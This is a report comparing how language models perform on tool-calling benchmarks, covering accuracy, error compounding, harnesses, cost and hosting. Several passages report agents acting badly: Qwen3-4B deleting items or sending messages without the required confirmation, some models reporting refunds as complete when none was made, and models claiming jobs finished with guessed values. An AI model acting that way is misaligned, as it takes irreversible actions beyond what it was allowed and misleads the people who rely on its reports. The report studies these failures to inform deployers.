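Every request in the dataset needs a tool, so models aren't penalized for calling tools unnecessarily. This may partly explain why watt-tool-8B did so badly elsewhere. In Docker's *Which local model should I use for tool calling?*, an undated test by a software company, it was one of two models from BFCL's list that had trouble with a simple shopping assistant. The problems included calling tools in reply to "Hi there!" and making calls with missing or malformed arguments. In a larger test of 21 models, a quantized version of watt-tool-8B came last with 48%, while a quantized 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 97%, level with GPT-4.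 Docker wanted quick answers rather than rigour, but watt-tool-8B's contrasting results are a good reason not to rely on one public test.

Training a model on the tools it will use can make its calls much more accurate. Zhang and Zhu trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on their dataset, which raised its selection score from 48% to 98% and its argument score from 41% to 89%. The 3-billion-parameter model then beat GPT-4o on this test. On three other datasets, its share of correct arguments rose by only 3, 9 and 20 points. A deployer with a stable set of tools and plenty of examples could get a cheap and accurate model this way, but should expect less from it when the tools change.

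### Models under two billion parameters

The cheapest models run on an ordinary processor, with no GPU and no charge per token. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five open-weight models of this kind in September, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The task was about as easy as a tool call can be, because each of the 100 prompts named the right tool and listed every argument and value. The model only had to put them into JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

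| Model | Right calls, always picking the likeliest token | Right calls, with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72% | 32% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Even these scores depended on a recovery program that extracted the JSON from any surrounding text. Only five of the 1,000 replies were usable JSON with nothing added. Format problems accounted for 89% of the failures, whereas most of the larger models in Zhang and Zhu's test had almost no trouble with format.

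The average also doesn't show which requests failed. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always chose the most likely next token, it got every calculation, email and to-do request right and every weather request wrong. Shahriar and Mastoi traced the weather failures to formatting. A deployer could probably fix such a consistent fault, or send weather requests elsewhere, but would not learn of it from a score of 75%.

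Running without a GPU was slow. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 31 seconds on average to write up to 50 tokens, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version took 11.

This test is close to a worst case for small models. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, some had no training in following instructions, and the test did not use the chat templates their developers provide. Kovalenko and Redchych got far better results by training slightly larger models for tool use. Three models that had succeeded on 4% to 25% of tasks reached 69% to 99% on tasks like those in training, and gained 26 to 55 percentage points on less familiar ones.

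### Constrained decoding

Serving software can force a model's output to fit a schema. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software normally picks from all of them. With constrained decoding, the software first excludes any token that could not continue a valid call. If the schema requires a whole number for an order number, the software allows only digits after `"order_number":`. In the field for a tool's name, it allows only text that leads to the name of a listed tool.

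The finished call then parses and fits the schema, as long as the model doesn't reach its output limit partway through and the software supports everything in the schema. This would probably have helped Qwen2.5-1.5B a lot. When the model used the most likely token at every step, all 25 of its failures were replies with no recoverable JSON, and the 75 calls that the program recovered were all correct. Shahriar and Mastoi did not try it, and some of the 25 might still have had the wrong contents if they had been made to fit the schema.

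Constrained decoding cannot ensure that a call's contents are correct. The software would allow the call to cancel order 4471 instead of 4417, because both numbers fit the schema.

It can also hide a failure that would otherwise be visible. If the schema requires an order number and the customer never gave one, the model has to make one up. A person would notice a missing number, but an invented one looks normal. If the deployer requires a tool call in every reply, the model can't decline to make the call either. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat under that rule, it answered by repeatedly calling a tool that echoes text.

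A deployer can avoid much of this by letting the model reply in plain text or mark a value as unknown. The shop's program still has to check that the order exists and belongs to the customer asking.

### How one mistake affects later calls

Most of the tests above start each call from a clean history. Even in Agarwal and colleagues' conversation tests, every turn began with the correct record of earlier turns. In actual use, an agent has to continue from its own earlier calls, including the wrong ones.

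Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues measured the difference in August in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026). Each of their tools takes a number and returns another, using a formula that the model never sees. The model must choose the next tool by a rule that depends on whether the latest number is odd or even, then copy that number in as the argument. A wrong choice produces a wrong number, which affects the rest of the chain.

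Each model did the same tasks in two ways. In one, the testers supplied the correct history before every call. In the other, the model continued from its own history. The table shows the average share of correct calls for llama-3.1-8b, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

| Calls in the chain | With a correct history | With the model's own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
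| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 |

Longer chains reduced accuracy only moderately when the model had a correct history, but with its own history it lost more than two-thirds of its remaining accuracy by six calls. The accuracy of a second small model, allam-2-7b, fell from 0.475 to 0.150 at that length.

Larger models did much better. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19% of its accuracy at six calls, and qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 steps. The qwen3.6-27b result is strong for an open-weight model that fits on one desktop machine, but 298 steps are too few to show it is reliable enough for long jobs. A model that got 0.5% of its calls wrong would still have about a 22% chance of making no errors in 298 steps, and by the earlier compounding formula it would fail nearly one in ten 20-call tasks.

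### Why exact-match scoring hides recovery

Across all the models, no call matched the stored answer in the 869 steps that followed a model's first mistake. The test could not have detected a recovery, however, because a model that has a wrong number cannot work out the right one without the hidden formula.

Noorain and colleagues therefore marked the saved replies again, counting a call as right if it followed correctly from the number the model actually had. By that standard, an earlier mistake reduced later accuracy by 15% for llama-3.1-8b and 32% for allam-2-7b, instead of 100%. Most of the lost accuracy came from continuing with a wrong number, and less from worse choices afterwards.

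Both scoring methods are useful to a deployer. If an agent looks up the wrong customer's order and then refunds it correctly, the wrong customer still gets the money, so exact matching rightly counts that as a failure. The second method helps the deployer decide what to fix. If the later steps are mostly sound, checking the first lookup will do more good than rewriting the refund instructions.

Real tools also give more clues than these hidden formulas do. When Agarwal and colleagues ran BFCL's conversation turns and scored the final state, the share of successful turns that included at least one failed call ranged from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 45% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Scoring that required one exact sequence of calls would have failed those turns, even though the customer would have got the right result.

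Noorain and colleagues ran a small study on a free service with daily limits. They collected between 49 and 273 tasks from each of five models, and a sixth model completed none. Only llama-3.1-8b did chains of eight calls, and it did 23 of them. The 15% and 32% figures are also imprecise, with ranges of 2% to 27% and 7% to 50%. All 389 errors that models made with a clean history came from misapplying the odd-or-even rule. The study is therefore better evidence of how errors spread than of how often an agent with ordinary business tools would make them.

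### Using single-call scores

Single-call tests give deployers a cheap way to rule out models that write unreadable calls, confuse similar tools or answer a greeting by searching the catalogue. The testing library behind Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page offers a simplified version for checking models before more complex tests. Based on the costs Agarwal and colleagues recorded, a thousand basic requests would cost about $1.80 with GPT-5.4 and 6 cents with Qwen 3.5 9B.

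A test built from the deployer's own requests and tool definitions screens models better than a public test set. Perhaps a quarter of the requests should have no suitable tool or lack a necessary detail. The scorer should accept every reasonable call, as Docker's did for "Add iPhone to cart", where the model could either add the item immediately or search for it first. Recording the four kinds of error separately helps the deployer decide what to do next, because constrained decoding may fix a model that fails only on format, but not one that picks the wrong tools.

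Failing a test of single tool calls is much stronger evidence about a model's reliability than passing one. Patil and colleagues found that leading models already excelled at single requests in 2025 but still struggled with memory and long tasks. You can't predict from a single-call score whether a model will detect a misleading result, recover from its own mistake or stop when the job is done.

Tests of individual tool calls also don't usually show whether the model should have asked the user first. Kovalenko and Redchych told Qwen3-4B to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. Before they trained it further, the model deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in their main test. A scorer that checks only the tool and its arguments could have marked all 94 calls correct.

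## Tests of complete tasks with tools

A test of complete tasks gives an agent a task, lets it make tool calls up to some limit, and checks whether the outcome is correct. It scores only the outcome, so wrong calls that the agent corrects don't lower its score. The result is a task success rate, which is the p in the earlier cost formulas, but measured on the tester's tasks rather than the deployer's.

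Tests of complete tasks are much harder to build than tests of single calls. The tester needs working tools with realistic data, often someone to play the user, and a marking method that accepts every reasonable solution. A fault in any of these can look like a mistake by the model.

### The tau-bench family

In τ-bench, the model works as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy on matters such as which tickets it may refund. When the conversation ends, the test program compares the database with the state it should be in. Steel.dev, which keeps a list of published scores, notes that no model has to judge the result.

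Two successors have extended the test. τ²-bench added telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, so the agent must sometimes talk the customer through a step. τ³-bench, from 2026, added voice conversations and questions about company documents.

Published τ³-bench scores are a poor way to compare open-weight and proprietary models. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page listed only four models, all with self-reported scores. The highest was 72.9%, from Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Steel.dev warns that submitters to the original τ-bench use different prompts, tool definitions and numbers of trials.

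Princeton University has paused adding new models to its independent comparison, *TAU-bench Airline*. In December 2025 it removed one agent's results because the agent's worked examples included questions from the test. The listed costs leave out cache discounts, so they overstate what most deployers would pay for a long conversation. Princeton now concentrates on reliability, using a cleaned-up subset of the 50 airline tasks that it calls *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With so few tasks, each one is worth at least two percentage points. OpenRouter runs airline tasks from the *τ-bench* family to compare hosts.

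The simulated customer can also make mistakes. According to Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) in *MultiVerse*, τ²-bench found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulated customer it took from τ-bench, and in 16% of conversations in its new telecom tasks. Such an error may not change the outcome, but an agent can fail because the simulated customer asked for the wrong thing.

### MultiVerse: jobs that span several services

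Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, simulated 35 services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe, with 809 tools between them. In August and September 2026 they gave 396 tasks to nine proprietary and three open-weight models. Each model tried every task three times in each of five harnesses, for a total of 71,280 attempts. An agent typically had about 150 tools from six services to choose from, and a typical reference solution took 17 calls.

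About a quarter of the tasks are plain jobs. Another quarter add instructions on how to work or what to report. Another group leaves out a fact that only the user knows, and a simulated user normally reveals it only if the agent asks. The last group combines missing facts with extra instructions.

In one task from the last group, a bakery customer wants bread rolls and croissants added to a Friday delivery, but no message gives the quantities. The agent has to enter the order in a spreadsheet, set an alarm for the preparation and text the customer. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the user and entered the right quantities, 6 and 24, with a valid call. In the plainest harness, the same model's call was also valid, but it entered one of each and told the customer that the order was in.

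An attempt has to pass every check that applies to its task. A program checks the final state of the services. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the agent's changes with a reference solution, reads the agent's final message and checks whether the agent followed the extra instructions. Human reviewers checked 200 attempts. Their corrections would have changed the outcome of eight, lowering the success rate in that sample from 44% to 42%.

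The tasks are hard by design. Annotators kept a task only if a model picked at random from three reference models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had failed it. This selection probably lowered those three models' scores the most. Success rates on ordinary office work should be higher for every model.

The table averages over the five harnesses and the four kinds of task.

| Model | Average success | Solved in at least one run | Solved in all three runs |
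|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 76.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 76.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.0% | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 72.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 72.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 49.2% | 71.2% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.6% | 67.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.6% | 60.2% | 19.7% |
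| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5% | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 34.3% | 55.9% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 18.7% | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| All twelve | 49.2% | 65.6% | 32.9% |

The best combination was GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, at 70.0%. The best with an open-weight model was Kimi K3 in OpenClaw, at 52.4%. Kimi K3 still beat three of the nine proprietary models on average. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, after the experiments ended.

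Google employees ran this test, which included Google's own models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came second. One Gemini model was the judge and another simulated the user. In the human review, the judge was about as accurate on Gemini models' attempts as on other models', but the sample could have revealed only a large bias, and it predates Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judge also can't pass an attempt that fails the program's check. Any bias toward Google's models is less likely to affect the gap between Astra and Kimi, since neither is a Google model.

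### Consistency over three runs

The gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra depends on how many runs must succeed. Kimi trailed by 6 points on tasks solved at least once, 19 points on average success rate, and 33 points on tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3). Kimi's outcome changed between runs on 45% of tasks, the highest share of any model tested, compared with 17% for Astra.

A deployer that can easily detect failures and retry without harm could therefore get much more out of Kimi than you would expect from its average score, while one that needs the same request handled properly every time would get much less. Frontier models are inconsistent too. GPT-5.4 solved 73% of the tasks at least once but only 34% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60% at least once and 20% every time.

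As on FinancialAuditBench, failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Astra solved 60% of the tasks in all three runs. It would have been expected to solve 32% in all three if every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent.

### When the agent should have asked

For tasks with missing facts, the agent was instructed to search the services first and then ask the user instead of guessing. In 29.5% of attempts at the tasks that had missing facts but no extra instructions, the agent finished without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied at least once. In 99 of 100 reviewed attempts without a reply, the agent had asked no real question, so the simulated user did not cause the missing replies.

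Astra consulted the user in 96% of attempts at these tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 48%. Some messages to the user were useless. Of 30 sampled first messages from Claude Fable 5, eight did not ask for the missing information, and in some of those eight the model reported finishing the job with a guessed value.

In most of the attempts that succeeded without a reply, the agent guessed and happened to match the user's choice. On one task, 45 attempts succeeded because the agent picked the playlist whose name sounded most like house music. An agent that guesses sensibly can do well in a trial but fail when a customer wants something unusual.

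A deployer can reduce damage by having its own program hold back any action that depends on a value the agent can't trace to a record or message. This is easiest for a few risky fields, such as amounts and recipients.

### Doing the job but breaking the rules

On the two groups of tasks with extra instructions, 31% of failed attempts met every requirement for the outcome but broke an instruction. In one task, the agent had to send a party-planning group the link to an album, then confirm in a single sentence without describing what it had done. GLM-5.2 sent the right message to the right group but failed because it then described how it had found the album.

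Whether a chatty confirmation should count as a failure depends on the deployer. It does no harm in most offices, but it can break a program that expects a fixed format. Other instructions in the test required the model to check a condition before acting, and failing to do that is harder to excuse. A deployer that doesn't care about the format of replies can expect somewhat higher success rates than these from all the models.

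Models also differed in the kinds of instruction they broke. GPT-6 Astra best followed instructions on when to ask and when to go ahead, violating them in 1.1% of checks. GLM-5.2 best followed instructions on procedure, such as not repeating calls, but still broke 10% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely did things in the wrong order. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories, so despite its low price per token, it is at a disadvantage in work governed by detailed rules.

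Wrong content caused more failures in these long tasks than bad formatting did. Badly formed replies ended only about 1% of the failed attempts, even though the test turned off constrained decoding. On plain tasks, 95% of failures involved a wrong final state. In a small sample of those failures, about half came from never finding the necessary record and a quarter from using a wrong target or value.

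### Changing the harness

The plainest of Yang and colleagues' five harnesses is a simple loop. The other four, Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenClaw, are programs that people use with their own models, and each adds its own instructions and way of handling the context. On average, these four made almost no difference, scoring 0.05 percentage points below the simple loop.

Particular combinations gained or lost a lot:

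| Model | Kind of task | Harness | Change from the simple loop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Plain | OpenClaw | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | OpenClaw | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Missing facts | OpenHands | +10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missing facts | OpenHands | −10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Missing facts and instructions | OpenClaw | −15.2 |

These are among the largest of 192 changes, so chance has probably exaggerated them, but some have a plausible cause. OpenClaw's instructions tell the model to look things up before asking, and to try another source when a search finds little. This helped Sonnet 5 on plain tasks. In the simple loop, it searched only the main calendar and changed the wrong meeting, while in OpenClaw it found the right one on a shared calendar.

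The same advice can backfire. On a task that needed a fact from the user, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw made between 151 and 159 tool calls looking for it. In the simple loop, it sent the user a question instead. If input grew at the same rate as in the earlier 40-turn example, 155 sequential calls would use about 25 million billed input tokens, 13 times as many as in that example.

Comparisons between harnesses contain a lot of noise. Running the same model in the same harness on the same task twice gave different outcomes in 21.7% of pairs. Switching from the simple loop to another harness gave different outcomes in 24.7%, only three points more. If a new harness fixes five failures out of twenty, some of them would probably have gone away on a second run with the old harness.

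Changing the harness moved no model more than two places in the overall ranking. This suggests choosing the model first and then tuning or replacing the harness, although the test understates what harnesses can do. Yang and colleagues removed features such as web access and the ability to run code for security, and they repaired faults that stopped some models from working. A deployer that installs one of these harnesses gets both the removed features and the original faults.

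### ToolTurns: short requests with follow-ups

In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), an open-weight model came within two points of a recent frontier model. The paper tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, with tools taken from a public marketplace of web services. A conversation opens with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" is on. If the agent asks, the simulated user supplies the missing details, in this case the team and month. The user then makes two further requests that depend on the conversation so far. The agent has about 27 functions to choose from on average.

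The table gives the share of single requests each model resolved, the share of conversations in which it resolved all three requests, and its average number of tool calls per conversation.

| Model | Requests resolved | All three resolved | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 67.9% | 37.7% | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 67.5% | 36.4% | 10.6 |
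| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 61.0% | 29.0% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 60.9% | 29.3% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 55.2% | 24.9% | 10.7 |

Size mattered little among the open-weight models. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2, with 744 billion, performed almost equally well. Gholami and colleagues ran Gemma 4 at 4-bit precision, which a deployer with modest hardware could also do.

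GLM-5.2 needed more than twice as many tool calls as Opus 4.8 to get nearly the same result. The extra calls reduce any saving from GLM's lower price per token.

All nine models did worse on the follow-up requests than on the first one. Opus 4.8 fell from 75% on the first request to 69% on the third, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 65% to 49%. Part of GPT-OSS's difficulty was following the test's protocol. In 56% of its conversations, it wrote a final answer as ordinary text instead of using the tool that marks a request as finished, so the conversation carried on. A deployer could fix that in the harness without changing the model. The marking may also explain part of the drop, because the judge sees only the tool results for the current request and can mark a fact as invented when the model had found it earlier.

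The study also graded each conversation for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, but those grades were a poor guide to success. GPT-5.4-mini got the best overall grade but resolved the second-smallest share of requests. It made few calls and wrote tidy answers, but it often stopped before resolving the request. Deployers who judge a trial by reading transcripts could also overrate such a model.

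### Why one gap is 18 points and the other 2

GLM-5.2 is the only model in both ToolTurns and MultiVerse. The proprietary models in ToolTurns are one frontier model, Opus 4.8, and three small OpenAI models. MultiVerse includes GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and stronger. In MultiVerse, GLM-5.2 trailed Astra by 34 points but Opus 4.6 by only 4. Opus 4.6's score is probably too low because of how the annotators chose the tasks. Still, the proprietary models in MultiVerse are 30 points apart, so the gap to the frontier depends heavily on which of them represents the frontier.

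Task length probably matters about as much. Opus 4.8 made 2.4 tool calls per request in ToolTurns, while a typical MultiVerse solution takes 17. Suppose one model gets 98% of its calls right, another gets 96% right, and neither recovers from a wrong call. They would complete 96% and 92% of two-call tasks, a gap of 4 points, but 71% and 50% of 17-call tasks, a gap of 21 points. The same small difference in accuracy per call can therefore produce results like those of either study.

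The simulated tools also differ. MultiVerse's tools are programs backed by databases, and they respond the same way each time. ToolTurns uses saved tool responses, and a language model makes one up when none is suitable. As a result, some problems are impossible. In one, the user wants the features of a Samsung phone, but the list of brands stops at Lenovo. Opus 4.8 passed by saying that the database was unreliable and answering from memory. A buyer can learn little about tool use from problems like this, and they can hide differences between models.

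The judge is another source of error. In ToolTurns, the open-weight GPT-OSS judged whether each request had succeeded, and it was also one of the nine models tested. Its agreement with human markers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) implies that it disagreed with them on roughly 15% of verdicts. If those disagreements were random errors by the judge, they would shrink a true gap of 2.4 points to the 1.7 observed. Random errors therefore have little effect on the gap, but systematic errors could have more. In one conversation, a tool gave the wrong Pacific time, Opus 4.8 corrected it, and the judge failed Opus for contradicting the tool.

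Quantization is an unlikely explanation. GLM-5.2 ran at 8-bit precision in MultiVerse, where it did badly, and at 4-bit in ToolTurns, where it did well. Kimi K3 ran at 4-bit in MultiVerse, but that is probably close to the format Moonshot publishes, since the download size is about 4.5 bits per parameter. Hosting may have contributed. Gholami and colleagues ran the open-weight models on their own serving software, while Yang and colleagues bought access through OpenRouter and excluded one host with known faults.

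ToolTurns is the closer match for a product that answers short questions with one or two lookups, and an open-weight model may do almost as well as a frontier model in such a product. MultiVerse is closer to the work of an agent that uses several systems on its own.

### When the tools themselves fail

Real tools time out, change without notice and contradict each other. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built a benchmark named ToolBench-X around such faults. It has 1,106 tasks, most of them needing about four tools, and each has one of five faults:

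- The tool no longer matches its description, for example because a field has a new name.
- Something between the model and the tool drops or alters an input.
- The tool times out or crashes.
- The result arrives in an unexpected form, such as with a unit added.
- Two sources disagree, or one is incomplete.

Every task is still solvable, for example by trying again or checking another source. The table shows the overall accuracy of eight of the twelve models and their results on the hardest and easiest kinds of fault.

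| Model | All faults | Altered inputs | Unexpected form of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 28% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43% | 27% | 66% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 42% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning (open-weight) | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 25% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 21% | 13% | 33% |

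Three open-weight models scored less than two points above Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 1,106 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so this is a tie. That is still a good result for Qwen3.5-35B, which is small enough to run on one desktop machine. Kimi K2.6 came last, which is surprising given its good scores elsewhere. It tended to use too few tools, but a problem with the host or the test program could also produce such an unexpectedly low score.

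After a first failed call, every model's most common response was to call the same tool again, which works for a timeout but rarely for a renamed field. Tian and colleagues then tested five models on 200 of the tasks to find out what would help. Telling a model what was wrong with the tool raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 11.5 points for giving it ten more rounds after it had failed.

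Deployers often control the tools, so they can act on this finding. An error message that names the missing field, or explains that the service is down and will be back in a minute, may improve reliability more than switching to a better model. The gain will usually be smaller than in the experiment, because the testers had planted the faults and knew exactly what to write in the messages.

### Scores that developers report for their own models

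*MCP-Atlas* (2026) uses real tools connected through MCP and scores each attempt by whether the final answer contains the required facts. In its first results, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%. In April 2026, Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls, and then rescored all the models. By June, the top score had reached 83.6%. Part of the rise may come from the new rules, and scores from before the change aren't comparable with later ones.

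Many of the scores in circulation come from the models' developers. The best open-weight result on the *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, compiled in mid-2026 by the software vendor CodingFleet, was GLM-5.2's 77.0%. That figure comes from GLM's developer, Z AI, whose table puts the proprietary model Opus 4.8 only 0.8 points ahead. Anthropic's own test gives Opus 4.8 a score of 82.2%, so the two companies' results for the same model differ by more than four points, several times the gap Z AI reported between the two models. In October the highest listed score was 89.2%, which LLM Reference traces to Meta's model card.

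MCP-Atlas tasks are much shorter than MultiVerse's, at three to six tool calls each. The small gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is consistent with the ToolTurns result for the same two models, although Z AI had an obvious interest in the gap being small.

Toolathlon is closer to long jobs because it checks the final state of real applications after work that spans several of them. But Yang and colleagues point out that it depends on live services, which can change between runs. Two models tested months apart may not have faced quite the same tasks.

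### What a hundred shop tasks cost

These benchmarks rarely include cost per attempt, but one developer, Salikhov (2026), measured it in *Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement*. Salikhov took an agent built for GPT-5.4-mini and swapped in ten open-weight models without changing anything else in its design. The benchmark has 100 tasks in a simulated online shop, including refunds, failed payments and stock counts. Salikhov ran most of the models at least three times. The scores include some partial credit.

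| Model | Average score | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.4-nano for minor steps | 91% | $1.18 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 87% | $2.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 85% | about $10.80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 83% | $1.19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | $5.65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | about $0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | $3.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55% | $0.82 |

Only two of the ten open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, cost less than the two proprietary models, and they were among the three least accurate. Gemma saves 0.4 cents per task but fails 21 percentage points more often, if the scores are treated as success rates. By the break-even formula, it is the better buy only if a failure costs less than 2 cents.

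Caching explains much of the difference in cost. About 95% of the GPT pair's input was cached and billed at a low rate. The hosts of GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B listed no cache discount, so Salikhov priced every repeated token in full. Kimi K2.7 would have cost about $10 if priced the same way. The GPT setup also used a very cheap model for minor steps. Each open-weight model had to handle every step itself, because the smaller open-weight models Salikhov first tried for the minor steps failed many tasks.

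The comparison favours GPT-5.4-mini because Salikhov had built the agent around that model's weaknesses. The open-weight models usually understood the task but lost marks at the end, for example by replying "nein" where the shop required a fixed code for "no". Better formatting code would fix that. More seriously, some models, mostly Llama and Mistral and occasionally Kimi, reported a refund as complete without having made it. Salikhov's remedy is to let the agent report success only if the log contains the corresponding call. He expects that an open-weight model could match GPT-5.4-mini on quality if the agent were retuned for it, though not always on cost or speed.

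## Tests of the same open-weight model on different hosts

All hosts of an open-weight model can download the same parameters, but each chooses its own serving software, precision, limits and default settings. Price is a poor guide to these differences. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues studied hosts in late 2025 on AI Ping, a Chinese marketplace where several of them work. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price, but they differed widely in speed, context window and error handling.

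### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. About a week later, Artificial Analysis published a comparison of the model's hosts. It had run the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest, 32 times on each host at high reasoning effort. The table gives the median scores reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025).

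| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

One question is worth 3.3 points, so Groq was only two questions behind the leaders. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which probably explains its score. Azure ran an old version of its serving software that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium, with no error message.

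The gap between hosts narrowed as they fixed their faults. Clark (2025) reports in *Provider Variance*, an OpenRouter article, that most hosts had similar scores by September. Hosts of DeepSeek V3.1, which had been out for longer, also had similar scores.

Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving the new GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. The Decoder reported that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on two others. Many of the points were lost to service failures rather than wrong answers. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits or cut replies short, and Epoch counted a question as wrong if it still had an error after three retries. Deployers who adopt an open-weight model in the first weeks after its release can therefore expect more hosting problems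 than those who wait.

None of these questions needed tools. Clark found that hosts differed much more in their tool calls than in their scores on standard benchmarks.

### Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test tool calls after users complained about Kimi K2 when other companies hosted it. The test sends each host the same 4,000 saved requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

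It first checks whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot does. If the host calls a tool on H requests, Moonshot on M, and both on T, the host's F1 score is

2T / (H + M)

The F1 score falls if the host calls tools too rarely or too often. Even a perfect host would not reach 100%, because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the average was 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, so it accepts scores above 80% and 73% respectively.

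The test also measures how many of the host's tool-call replies fit the tools' schemas. The table gives results from 15 November 2025.

| Host | K2 0905, F1 | K2 0905, valid | K2 Thinking, F1 | K2 Thinking, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | reference | 100% | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% | at least 73% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | at least 80% | 99.8% | at least 73% | 99.0% |
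| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% | at least 73% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | at least 80% | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | at least 80% | 72.4% | at least 73% | 95.7% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% | at least 73% | 84.6% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | not listed | not listed |

A host can get a low F1 score by calling tools too rarely or too often. Nebius called a tool on 644 requests and Moonshot on 1,274. The F1 formula implies that Nebius called a tool on only about 38% of the requests where Moonshot did. An agent using Nebius would often answer from memory when it should have looked something up. Chutes, serving K2 Thinking, called a tool on nearly all the requests where Moonshot did, but also on about 1,750 others.

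A host's results with one model don't reliably predict its results with another. DeepInfra's tool calls were all valid with K2 0905, but 13% were invalid with K2 Thinking. Groq's calls were all valid too, but it made them at the wrong times often enough to fail the F1 check.

The test treats Moonshot's own service as correct, and Moonshot competes with the hosts it is grading. The test also checks only whether tool calls are valid, not whether they are right for the task.

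MiniMax, another Chinese developer, runs a similar test and has mostly found smaller differences. In February 2026, between 96.2% and 98.7% of calls to its M2.5 model were valid on four other companies' services, compared with 97.3% on its own, according to MiniMax. A month earlier, GMICloud was a clear outlier with the M2.1 model. It failed to answer 16% of requests even after up to ten attempts at each, and 15% of its tool calls were invalid.

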